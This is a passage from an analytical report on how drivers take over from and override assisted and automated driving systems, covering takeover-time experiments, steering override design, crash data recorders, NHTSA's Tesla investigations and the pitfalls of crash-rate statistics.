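Response times are skewed because nobody can respond in much less than half a second, but a few drivers take very long. Liang and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 s on average to respond to a request that wasn't urgent, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s. If those times followed a lognormal distribution, a common shape for response times, half the drivers would respond within 4.0 s, but one in 20 would need more than 7.8 s and about one in 80 more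 than 10 s.

Zhang and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.82) between the mean takeover time and its standard deviation. Conditions that slow the average driver therefore tend to slow the slowest drivers even more. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that collisions are outliers in the distribution. A manufacturer could truthfully report an average takeover time well within the time available even though some drivers crashed.

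UN Regulation 157 normally allows ten seconds after a transition demand, which would be enough for nearly all the drivers who were reading in Li's experiment. If the software could still drive, it would bring the vehicle to a controlled stop for those who took longer. The regulation is less reassuring after a severe failure, because the stopping manoeuvre may begin at once and the average driver who was reading would contribute nothing for the first four seconds.

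These times are also relevant to what counts as a culpable delay in German law. The driver in the earlier roadworks example put down a book and took the wheel in four seconds. The younger drivers who were reading in Li's experiment averaged 3.61 s, so a court that called four seconds culpable would be blaming the driver for a fairly ordinary response.

Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed warning time suits every driver. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need to take over and add a buffer. If the car gave everyone much more time instead, drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. The proposal is appealing, but it depends on predicting takeover times for unusually slow drivers, which are probably the hardest to predict.

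### The first input is not yet control

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first conscious input, often defined as turning the wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Some measure to an earlier point. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 participants got a countdown warning of 4, 8 or 12 seconds and took over by pressing a red button on the wheel. Pressing a button shows that the driver has decided to take over, but not that the driver knows where the other cars are.

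*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) focuses on the first seconds after a handover because the driver's mental state changes quickly then and the risk is higher. The researchers recorded people's driving during those seconds in a simulator built around a full-size car.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads in cars that used either factory-fitted Level 2 systems or openpilot, an open-source alternative. In about two-thirds of the takeovers made by braking or steering, the driver began to brake or steer before the system disengaged, but typically less than a tenth of a second before.

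In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured the danger by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after disengagement. In the closing cases, the median time until the conflict had passed was about 2.1 s.

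This doesn't mean taking over made things worse, since drivers often take over because a gap is closing. Time to collision can also keep falling while a driver brakes adequately. For example, a car 30 m behind a lorry and closing at 10 m/s has a time to collision of 3 s. If the driver brakes steadily at 2 m/s² and the lorry holds its speed, the car stops closing with 5 m to spare, but the time to collision falls for the first 2.8 s, to about 2.2 s. To make it rise at once, the driver would have to brake harder than 10²/30, or 3.3 m/s².

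A crash one or two seconds after an override may result from a danger that was already growing while the software was driving. An investigator can use the time of the override to establish when the driver began to act, but by then it may have been too late to avoid the crash.

### Noticing a mistake without an alert

Far fewer researchers have tested unprompted overrides. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (Paula, Bauder and colleagues, 2023) describes one such test, with 32 drivers in a moving simulator. The researchers first drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla on a country road, recorded how the cars ran wide in tight bends, and programmed the simulator to do the same.

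The fault came from the UN's 3 m/s² cap on sideways acceleration, which limits how fast the car can corner. On the bend in the experiment, which had a radius of 190 m, the car drifts over the centre line at speeds above √(3 × 190) = 23.9 m/s, or 86 km/h.

The software drove faultlessly for 8.7 km before the bend. One participant distrusted it and steered manually. The other 31 all crossed into the oncoming lane, 29 of them with their hands off the wheel, although none had been given a distracting task. On average, they first moved their hands 0.37 s after the tyre touched the line, began steering 0.44 s later, and took another 0.65 s to reach the full steering angle. They spent 1.91 s in the oncoming lane. An approaching car was 2.75 s away when they crossed the line, so they typically got back with less than a second to spare.

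The drivers reacted quickly once they saw the problem. More worryingly, none of those using the system acted before the car reached the line. Until then, the car had seemed to be taking the bend normally, and a driver who grabbed the wheel at every bend would be overriding software that nearly always steers correctly. Unprompted overrides are hard partly because the driver has a fraction of a second to tell a mistake from ordinary driving.

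In an experiment by Paula and colleagues, drivers began steering after 0.81 s on average, so the one-second minimum in UN Regulation 171 is realistic for someone who sees the problem at once. But the drivers needed 1.46 s to reach the full steering angle, and a mistaken swerve at the UN limits can start to take a car out of its lane in about one second. The researchers also chose participants aged 24 to 46 to avoid the slower reactions of older people.

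The experiment had no comparison group driving the same bend manually, but Paula and colleagues cite a crosswind experiment by Shen and colleagues in which drivers took 1.27 s to steer with the system on and 0.69 s when driving manually. Experts who reconstruct crashes commonly assume a steering reaction time of 0.6 to 1.2 s, based on manual driving. Paula and colleagues suggest 1.18 to 1.74 s for drivers whose hands were off the wheel. An extra half second could change an expert's opinion on whether a driver could have avoided a crash.

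#### Overriding unnecessary braking

Paula and colleagues also made the simulated car brake at 5 m/s² for no reason, with a lorry following. Drivers could override the braking only by pressing the accelerator, and 7 of the 32 did so before the car stopped. Nine didn't move their right foot, nine rested it on the accelerator without pressing, and seven pressed the brake. Half the participants had read an information sheet, based on manufacturers' manuals, that explained how to override the braking, but they did no better than the others.

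The seven who succeeded took 1.91 s on average. By then, a car braking at 5 m/s² from 100 km/h would have slowed to about 66 km/h, and it may be too late to prevent a rear-end collision.

Most of these drivers could interrupt emergency braking but didn't when they needed to. Their hesitation is understandable, because a collision warning normally means that something is in the way, and accelerating would be disastrous if the warning were right. A court should probably expect much less of a driver in this situation than of one who only has to brake.

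#### Acting before a hazard develops

In the 2026 simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising a hands-off system made their first relevant manoeuvre later and had a shorter time to collision than drivers who steered and braked themselves. Most manual drivers acted proactively, for instance when a pedestrian approached the road.

A driver supervising the software has less reason to act early. If the software is about to slow down anyway, braking first is unnecessary and may switch off the speed control. But waiting to see whether the software will respond uses up the time when an override would be easy.

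### Drivers who saw the object and hit it

The best-known study of driver supervision is *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), in which researchers at Volvo Cars tested 106 drivers on a Swedish test track. In two of its experiments, 76 people supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes and then had to avoid an object that the car ignored. Of these, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

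Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) describe the method more fully in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. A safety driver in the back seat stood in for the software. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h. The researchers told participants that the system might not handle objects in the lane and that they could steer or brake at any time. An observer watched participants' eyes on video and triggered reminders if they looked away too much.

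After half an hour, the car ahead suddenly changed lanes and revealed either a bag of rubbish or an inflatable copy of a car, about 60 m away. Hard braking (7 m/s²) from 70 km/h takes about 27 m, so a driver who only braked had to start within about 1.7 s to stop in time. A driver could have started steering later and still avoided the object. The object had also been briefly visible about 11 s before the car reached it.

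Almost all of the people who crashed (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, and 77% said they hadn't realised they needed to act, or had realised too late. They saw the object but thought the car would deal with it.

Regulation 171's warnings for looking away wouldn't have gone off for these drivers, because they were looking at the object ahead. They may also have been paying close attention to the situation but been wrong about what the car would do.

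#### Do hands on the wheel help?

Pipkorn and colleagues examined the same 76 drivers to see whether holding the wheel made a difference. The researchers had required 30 of them to keep their hands on the wheel and let the other 46 choose. The requirement didn't make drivers respond sooner, and the two groups crashed at similar rates. Drivers who crashed responded later than the others at every step, from their first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some hit the object without touching the wheel.

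This result and that of the bend experiment, where drivers lost 0.44 s bringing their hands to the wheel, are probably both right. Having a hand on the wheel saves time once the driver has decided to steer, and it may let the driver feel the wheel turn during a mistaken swerve. But it doesn't help the driver notice a rubbish bag that the software hasn't detected.

All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the automation, but they did so afterwards, and some may have exaggerated their earlier trust to explain why they had done nothing. Their high trust is more striking because the instructions and training should have made them more cautious than a car dealer's typical handover to a buyer would.

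The 28% figure isn't a crash rate for ordinary driving. With only 76 drivers, statistical uncertainty alone gives a range of roughly 19% to 39%. The test car also gave no collision warning and never braked by itself. Automatic emergency braking would probably have prevented or softened many of the crashes into the inflatable car, though perhaps not those into the rubbish bag.

### How the wheel responds to the driver

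A driver who decides to act needs to be able to override the steering easily, but not by accident. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, researchers at Delft set the override threshold at 0.2 N·m. On a typical wheel, that is a force of about 1 N at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple. The UN limit on the force needed to override is 50 N.

A low threshold for overriding the steering gives the driver control almost immediately, but a resting hand could trigger an override. If the threshold is high, the driver may be pushing hard against the motor when it disengages, and the sudden loss of resistance can make them steer too far. The steering assistance also disappears just when the driver may be in difficulty. Participants in the Delft experiment complained about abrupt takeovers and the effort of readjusting, and some mentioned overshooting.

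Some cars measure force on the steering wheel both to check that the driver is holding it and to detect an override, so an attentive driver can lose the assistance by applying too little force or too much. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, Tesla drivers said that the system sometimes failed to detect a resting hand, and one reported that it then switched itself off.

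#### Sharing control instead of handing it over

The Delft researchers compared two designs. With traded control, the software's steering force dropped to zero as soon as the driver's force exceeded the threshold, and began to return only after the driver's force had stayed below it for more than a second. With haptic shared control, the driver and the software could both turn the wheel at once. The driver felt the software's force continuously and could correct it without switching it off.

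Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-way road. They could steer, but the speed stayed at 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the participants had to stop it.

People's reaction times were 1.33 standard deviations shorter with shared control than with traded control, which is a large difference. They also kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist (by 0.35 standard deviations) and used less peak force (by 0.57 standard deviations).

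Shared control's advantage in reaction time may come partly from how the researchers measured it. They timed drivers until they took over the steering under traded control, but only until their force first opposed the software's under shared control. A driver already correcting the wheel may reach that point sooner without having understood the danger any earlier. The longer time to collision doesn't depend on when a reaction was counted, so it is better evidence of a real benefit, though the benefit it shows is smaller.

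The researchers treat their results as preliminary because the participants came from a narrow group and both designs were deliberately simple. The participants had also heard that the software might cause collisions, and after a few trials they would have expected it to. A drawback of shared control is that a driver may have to resist the software when it is wrong. Some participants disliked feeling forced into a move.

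Drivers' sense of control was a poor indicator of how quickly they acted. After the researchers adjusted for control mode and other measures, slower reactions were associated with higher ratings for having sufficient control. The researchers suggest that a late, forceful correction may feel more like control than an early, gentle one.

#### What owners say about cooperative steering

Some Level 2 cars already let the driver adjust the steering within the lane without switching the assistance off, a feature engineers call cooperative steering. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, Nissan, Tesla and General Motors cars about it. Of the four manufacturers, only Ford and Nissan had systems that worked this way at the time.

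IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that owners of cooperative systems were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. This is encouraging, but it reflects what owners said they would do rather than how they drove. Buyers of different brands may also differ in how cautious they are, regardless of how the steering works.

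Most owners believed that their own system was cooperative, whether or not it was. An owner who wrongly believed this might nudge the wheel to avoid a pothole, unknowingly switch off the steering assistance, and then let go. Regulation 171 already lets systems stay on through small corrections. The evidence isn't yet strong enough to require this everywhere, but keeping the assistance on seems a better default than cutting it off, as long as the driver can still easily overpower the software.

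### Volunteers, owners and driver monitoring

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues used a real car, and in almost all of this research nobody could get badly hurt. Simulators can reproduce the sight and even the motion of a swerve, but not the fear. Volunteers also expect something to happen because they know they are in an experiment.

Takeover times in real cars can be quite different from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues describe an analysis by Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took 1.14 s on average, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. Test drivers, whose job is to wait for mistakes, would naturally respond faster than someone using the system on the way to work, so the gap doesn't mean that simulators make ordinary drivers look too slow.

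An hour in a laboratory also can't reproduce months of trouble-free driving. With experience, an owner may learn where the software goes wrong, as the Mountain View driver did, but experience can also make people careless. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, after a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers showed signs of disengagement more than twice as often as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

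Drivers also adapt to the monitoring. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, a later IIHS field study, followed volunteers whose cars received updates to both the steering and the attention reminders. A driver who has learned when the warning comes can touch the wheel in time and look away again, so drivers may get fewer warnings because they have learned the timing rather than because they are supervising the car better.

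None of the 14 systems rated in *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* met all of IIHS's requirements for driver monitoring. Ford's came close but didn't detect when the driver's hands were busy with something else. BMW's didn't react when testers covered the camera, and the Mercedes-Benz system had no driver-monitoring camera.

#### The carmakers' case

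Carmakers argue that a system that monitors the driver's eyes doesn't also need to require hands on the wheel. In January 2023 their international association, OICA, and the German research groups TU Munich, fka and IKA presented *Level 2 hands-off (L2H-off)* (2023), a study of hands-off Level 2 driving, to the UN task force on driver assistance. The study's record lists two sets of comments in response. In March 2024 OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA proposed that systems be allowed to omit hands-on requests, according to UNECE documents. The 01 series of Regulation 171 later allowed hands-free driving on motorways.

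The Volvo experiments support the carmakers' position on keeping hands on the wheel, but give less support to the broader claim that monitoring keeps drivers ready to intervene. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel, but more than a quarter of the drivers still crashed. Victor and colleagues concluded that designers should either not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must lead. This conclusion carries extra weight because it comes from a carmaker's own researchers.

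Carmakers could make a better reply by pointing to a further analysis, cited by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which 70% of the people who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road during the half hour before. They were looking at the object when it mattered, but their earlier glances might have shown that they were at risk. A car that tracked attention over a whole journey could perhaps have warned them or locked them out of the automation in time. It would still have missed the other 30%, and it would be useful only if it didn't lock out too many drivers who would have coped.

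Regulators could also test directly whether drivers override the system in time, which limits on steering force and timers on the driver's gaze don't measure. *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, by Wiggerich at Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, describes work on a way to assess Level 2 systems by how well they keep drivers engaged. If such a test included an unannounced mistake by the system, an approval authority could count how many ordinary drivers corrected it in time.

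## Crash data and investigations

After a real crash, investigators have to use whatever data the car stored to work out what the driver and the software each did, whereas researchers running an experiment can film a volunteer's eyes and hands throughout.

### What cars record

UN Regulation 157 has detailed recording rules, but they cover only cars with an automated lane keeping system. Paragraph 8 requires a recorder that logs each time the system switches on or off, issues a transition demand, suppresses a driver's input, begins a minimum risk manoeuvre or detects a collision. Each entry includes the reason where there is one, so an investigator can tell whether the driver used the off switch or steered past the override threshold. Entries for at least the last 30 seconds must be readable, even after an impact as severe as those in UN crash tests.

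The timestamps are in whole seconds, which is imprecise for a dispute about an override. In the earlier roadworks example, a car travelling at 90 km/h hit a lorry two seconds after the driver took over. A recorded gap of two seconds could be anything from just over one second to just under three, and at that speed the car would travel between 25 and 75 m. The driver needed about 45 m to stop, so these entries alone couldn't show whether there was enough room.

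Most new cars also have an event data recorder, which saves speed, pedal use and similar readings when a crash triggers it. American recorders have typically covered the five seconds before a crash, taking two readings a second. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule extending this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second in future models. US rules don't require these recorders to store whether an assisted driving system was on.

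Investigators usually need the manufacturer's logs, so a likely defendant often holds the best evidence. After the crash in Katy, Texas, Tesla's head of AI published some of the car's data within three days, according to Engadget, more than three weeks before the NTSB released its preliminary findings. The two accounts agree about the accelerator. But a company can choose which logs to publish, and it has less reason to publish them quickly when they show a software error.

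### Why "off at impact" settles little

Suppose an assisted driving system is driving a car at 108 km/h (30 m/s) towards a stationary lorry. An invented log of the last five seconds might look like this:

| Time before impact | Speed | Assisted driving system | Driver's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 s | 108 km/h | On | None |
| 3.0 s | 108 km/h | On | None |
| 1.0 s | 108 km/h | On | None |
| 0.8 s | 108 km/h | Switches off because the driver brakes | Hard braking |
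| 0 s | 88 km/h | Off | Hard braking |

The system was off when the car hit the lorry, and the manufacturer could truthfully say so. But the software had controlled the car for 4.2 of the last five seconds without slowing down. The driver did nothing during those 4.2 seconds, then braked too late to stop. If they had started braking 1.5 seconds earlier, at 7 m/s², the car would have stopped short of the lorry. The log can't show whether the driver was looking at the lorry. That would take footage from a camera inside the car.

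Fortune (2022) reported that in the crashes NHTSA was examining in 2022, many of them into stopped emergency vehicles, Autopilot shut off less than a second before impact on average.

### The American reporting order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, requires companies to report a serious crash if an assisted or automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The order therefore covers crashes in which the system disengaged shortly before impact. For assisted driving, a crash is serious if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Companies must report within five days of hearing about the crash, even if they heard from a newspaper and haven't checked the facts. Reporting duties are wider for automated driving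 systems and include many minor collisions.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form. It defended the 30 seconds as allowing for the time a handover takes and for mode confusion, in which a driver is mistaken about whether the system is on. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a regulation.

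Because the window is long, "engaged" in these reports doesn't necessarily mean that the software was driving at impact. The definition even includes a driver's failed attempt to switch the system on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey. Tesla redacted the details of that crash, and the word "engaged" alone can't establish that the software steered the car across the median.

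Companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative. The narrative matters most here because it would tell readers who steered or braked. Two senators complained in a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts such details. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raised the same problem in November. NHTSA replies that federal law requires it to protect confidential business information.

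The order can also miss crashes that the automation helped to cause. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, crashed into oncoming traffic in 2026 after bending down for his phone, mistakenly thinking Full Self-Driving was on, according to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*. If a driver makes that mistake more than 30 seconds after the system was last on, the company doesn't have to report the crash.

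### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA can see what the public can't, and it can demand logs and video. Its Autopilot investigation, known as EA22-002, covered 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. In its closing summary, NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the agency set aside 489 of them, mostly because it had too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot wasn't in use. The other 467 fell into three groups:

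| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver's steering had unintentionally ended the steering assistance | 111 | 0 |

NHTSA's more detailed *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver before 109 of the frontal crashes. The estimate was at least five seconds in 59 of them, two to five seconds in 42, and less than two seconds in eight. Among the 135 incidents in which the agency could tell what the driver did, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all in 82%, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

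Five seconds should be enough for most people who are watching the road. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed 2.72 seconds on average, although most of them received an alert. So in most of these crashes the override probably worked and the driver had time to use it but didn't.

The 82% figure describes how the crashes NHTSA studied happened, so it doesn't show how often drivers fail to override in time. Drivers who brake early enough rarely crash, which keeps most of them out of the data. If drivers promptly corrected 99% of Autopilot's errors, the remaining 1% would still produce a set of crashes in which almost everyone reacted late.

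The visibility figures also depend on hindsight. A driver who sees a stopped lorry for five seconds may spend the first three expecting the car to brake. Drivers in Volvo's test-track experiments had the same expectation as they watched the car approach an object and hit it. In many of the crashes NHTSA had examined by 2022, drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla's monitoring criteria then required. This supports the experimental finding that holding the wheel doesn't make drivers notice what the software has missed.

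NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a system that did much of the driving, and that this led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". It called Tesla an outlier among the manufacturers it compared.

### Overrides the driver didn't intend

The 111 crashes that followed an accidental override are the most useful for judging what an override proves. In each, the driver apparently turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer without realising it. The cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering.

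NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. A rough calculation shows why there was so little time. A car travelling at 110 km/h and pointing one degree away from the direction of the road moves sideways at about 0.5 m/s. Starting from the middle of a 3.5 m lane, a car 1.8 m wide reaches the lane line in about 1.6 seconds.

The logs in these cases correctly record that the driver overrode the steering. A lawyer might present that entry as proof that the driver chose to take control, when the driver believed the software was still in control. An investigator therefore needs to check whether the driver kept steering afterward, as someone who takes over on purpose normally does.

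The design contributed to the confusion. Autopilot resisted manual steering and then switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. The competing systems that NHTSA tested suspended their steering while the driver turned the wheel, then resumed it automatically. NHTSA's findings are good evidence for the cooperative steering that IIHS asked owners about, because they come from crashes rather than from what people said they would do. But NHTSA didn't report how many crashes the competing designs had, so its findings can't show how many of the 111 crashes those designs would have prevented.

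### The recall and the review of the remedy

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 American cars with Autopilot, and NHTSA closed the investigation the following April. The remedy was a software update intended to make warnings more effective and reduce mode confusion. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 98.8% of the cars had it by the end of 2025. That is an excellent completion rate, but it doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention.

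When NHTSA closed EA22-002, it opened a review of the remedy, citing 20 crashes in updated cars that matched the earlier types. In tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency couldn't find a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). Auto Dealer Today's *Tesla Recall Over Autopilot Probed* (2024) reported that part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and that the owner could reverse it.

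The 20 crashes show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but NHTSA gave no mileage to compare them with, so it's unclear whether the update reduced it. The test result is more worrying, because an inattentive driver with a covered camera is the person the warnings are for. The review still appears to be open more than two and a half years later.

### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

NHTSA has since turned to investigating Full Self-Driving, which does more of the driving than Autopilot. One investigation concerns glare, fog and other conditions in which the cameras see poorly. NHTSA opened it in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. It now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

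In the crashes reviewed for NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and gave no alert about its cameras until immediately before impact. The agency counted nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of them. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024. It began work on the update the next day. NHTSA suspects that gaps in how Tesla labelled its data led to under-reporting.

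Drivers can see through a windscreen in glare, so an attentive driver might have braked in some of these crashes. But a driver who supervises software has to guess what it can detect. If the car warned when its cameras were working poorly, the driver would know when to stop relying on them.

The other main investigation, opened in October 2025, covers 2.88 million cars and traffic violations such as running red lights. NHTSA had 58 reports when it opened the investigation, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). The agency said it would assess whether drivers had a warning or adequate time to respond. This assessment comes closer than any federal standard to testing whether an override is usable. If a car waits at a red light and then suddenly drives off, a driver whose foot is resting on the floor may have a second or less to brake before the car enters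 the junction.

In January 2026, Tesla asked for more time to answer some of the questions, partly because its keyword searches for traffic violations returned many irrelevant records. NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 February. By early December, the agency appears to have neither upgraded nor closed the investigation.

NHTSA is also considering a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), opened on 9 October, covers about 1,000 vehicles and is based on a few videos. A Cybercab has no brake pedal, so if the allegation is true, its passenger cannot brake to correct the speed.

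### The Katy crash, cause and fault

The 2026 crash in Katy shows that establishing who or what controlled a vehicle does not necessarily establish who was at fault. Fortune reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The NTSB found that he had overridden it with the accelerator, so his account was incomplete, though not necessarily dishonest.

Other evidence about the driver's intent is mixed. Engadget reported that, according to Tesla's data, the accelerator was still pressed after the car hit the house. That is consistent with his statement that he had passed out, but also with his mistaking the accelerator for the brake and continuing to push it. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches suggest a reason for pressing the accelerator, but hardly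 for driving at 70 mph towards the end of a residential street.

The Next Web also wrongly reported that the NTSB had found the driver, not the software, responsible for causing the crash. According to its page, the NTSB is still investigating all aspects of the crash to determine the probable cause. It could eventually name the driver's input as the cause and still recommend that cars resist a floored accelerator when there is a house ahead.

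NHTSA has looked several times at whether Teslas accelerate by themselves. Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall* reports that on 4 December 2026 the agency denied a petition to recall 2.2 million cars over an alleged electronic fault, concluding that driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, had probably caused the reported incidents. The petition covered cars built from 2013 to 2023, but the Katy car was a 2025 model. The decision makes an electronic fault less plausible in general, but it doesn't settle whether a car should protect people from a driver who presses the wrong pedal.

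Investigators try to find out what would have prevented a crash, and they often find more than one answer. A court decides whether a particular person or company breached a legal duty, and a criminal court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt. For manslaughter in Texas, the prosecution must prove that the driver was reckless. If he really had passed out without warning, he could have caused the death with his foot on the pedal and still not be guilty of any crime.

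Regulators' decisions don't settle fault either. When NHTSA uses the phrase "foreseeable misuse", it criticises both the driver, for misusing the system, and the manufacturer, for not preventing it, but it doesn't divide the damages between them. Closing an investigation doesn't clear the manufacturer. When NHTSA closed one into Teslas that braked for no apparent reason, it wrote that the closure did not mean it had found the cars free of defects.

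### Are cars safer with the software on?

Individual crashes can't show whether assisted driving prevents more crashes than it causes. For that, researchers need to divide crashes by distance driven, and the result depends heavily on where people use the software. Suppose that software and human drivers are equally safe, with 0.2 crashes per million km on motorways and 1.0 in cities:

| | Motorway | City | Crashes | Crashes per million km |
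|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software on | 90 million km | 10 million km | 28 | 0.28 |
| Manual driving | 40 million km | 60 million km | 68 | 0.68 |

The software appears to have less than half the crash rate, although it is no safer on either kind of road.

Tesla's submission for European approval, *Article 39*, avoids this mistake by comparing collision rates on similar roads. It reports that American drivers using Full Self-Driving had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than people driving Teslas manually with active safety features. The comparison group is also reasonable. According to the letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's public claims have compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is older and has less safety equipment.

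Tesla concedes that its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or how difficult the situation was. These could matter a lot, because drivers choose when to use the software. If someone takes over in heavy rain, the riskiest kilometres are counted as manual driving. Successful overrides also make the software look safer than it is, since a crash that the driver prevented doesn't count against it. The figures therefore measure the driver and software together. If they are right, they support supervised driving, but they can't show that supervision is unnecessary.

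The result also depends on how long after an override a crash still counts against the software. Tesla's public statistics include crashes up to five seconds after the system was last active, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds. A shorter window is defensible, because a crash 25 seconds after a handover may have nothing to do with the software. But in the accidental overrides that NHTSA studied in detail, up to 12 of the 55 crashes (22%) came five seconds or more after the steering assistance ended. If Full Self-Driving followed the same pattern, a five-second window could miss about a fifth of the crashes that follow accidental overrides.

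The manufacturer's figures miss some crashes. Tesla's automatic reports depend on a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna, and in the Autopilot investigation NHTSA found that these reports mostly covered crashes that set off an airbag or similar device. Only 18% of crashes reported to American police set off an airbag. According to the senators, Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader group that would make Tesla's rate look better. But Tesla's competitors mostly wait for customers to report a crash, so a simple count of reports can make Tesla look worse by comparison.

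#### The evidence behind the Dutch approval

Tesla reported that its engineering fleet drove more than 793,000 miles (about 1.28 million km) in eight European countries with no collisions caused by the software's performance. At the usual 95% statistical limit, the true rate could still be as high as one such collision per 264,000 miles (425,000 km). A motorist who drives 12,000 km a year would take about 35 years to cover that distance, and one crash in 35 years is not unusual. The people supervising the software were also professionals rather than ordinary motorists.

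Because crashes are rare, Tesla also counted warning signs such as activations of automatic emergency braking, which were 77% to 97% less frequent in Europe with the software on. This is encouraging, since software that keeps a good distance rarely needs emergency braking. But if emergency braking relies on the same cameras as the software, a hazard the cameras miss may trigger neither normal nor emergency braking, and the figures would leave out the most dangerous errors.

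One of Tesla's statistics is relevant to the driver's chance to override. Regulation 171 bars a system from starting a manoeuvre within seven seconds of asking the driver to look at the road. Tesla requested an exemption, arguing that only 0.6% of 513 million lane changes in North America followed such a request. That is still about three million lane changes that began just after the car detected the driver looking away.

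RDW says it tested the system for more than 3,000 hours, checked how Tesla had collected its data, and had its own experts review the statistics. It compared test cars using the software in Europe with recent Teslas that lacked it but met European safety rules. That partly answers ETSC's request for evidence of a benefit beyond the crash-avoidance equipment that EU law already requires. However, RDW used only 1.8 million km of driving with the software, which is far too little to compare serious crashes, and it hasn't published enough for outsiders to check the comparison.

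### Public reports in America, private ones in Europe

NHTSA updates its public crash data every month. The agency expects about 3,700 reports a year on assisted driving alone. It doesn't collect the distance driven, and describes its crash-reporting order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies. Requiring mileage would burden manufacturers without connected cars, but Tesla already publishes its own totals, so NHTSA could at least require figures from companies that advertise a crash rate.

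In the Netherlands, RDW requires Tesla to report on the system every month instead of every year, and can investigate the company or impose measures on it. The reports probably give RDW distances driven and operating data that NHTSA doesn't routinely receive. But the public gets only summaries, such as the statement that there had been no "relevant incidents" in 24 million km, with no explanation of what counts as relevant.

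Europe has better rules than the United States for data recorders in Level 3 cars, but manufacturers are dropping Level 3 systems from their new models. For the assisted driving systems that people use, American researchers can count the reported crashes but can't calculate a crash rate, and European researchers can do neither. A carmaker with connected cars could, at little cost, publish its crashes and kilometres driven together, by road type and with the time of any override. Outsiders could then check most of the claims that Tesla and its critics make.

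## Court cases against drivers and manufacturers

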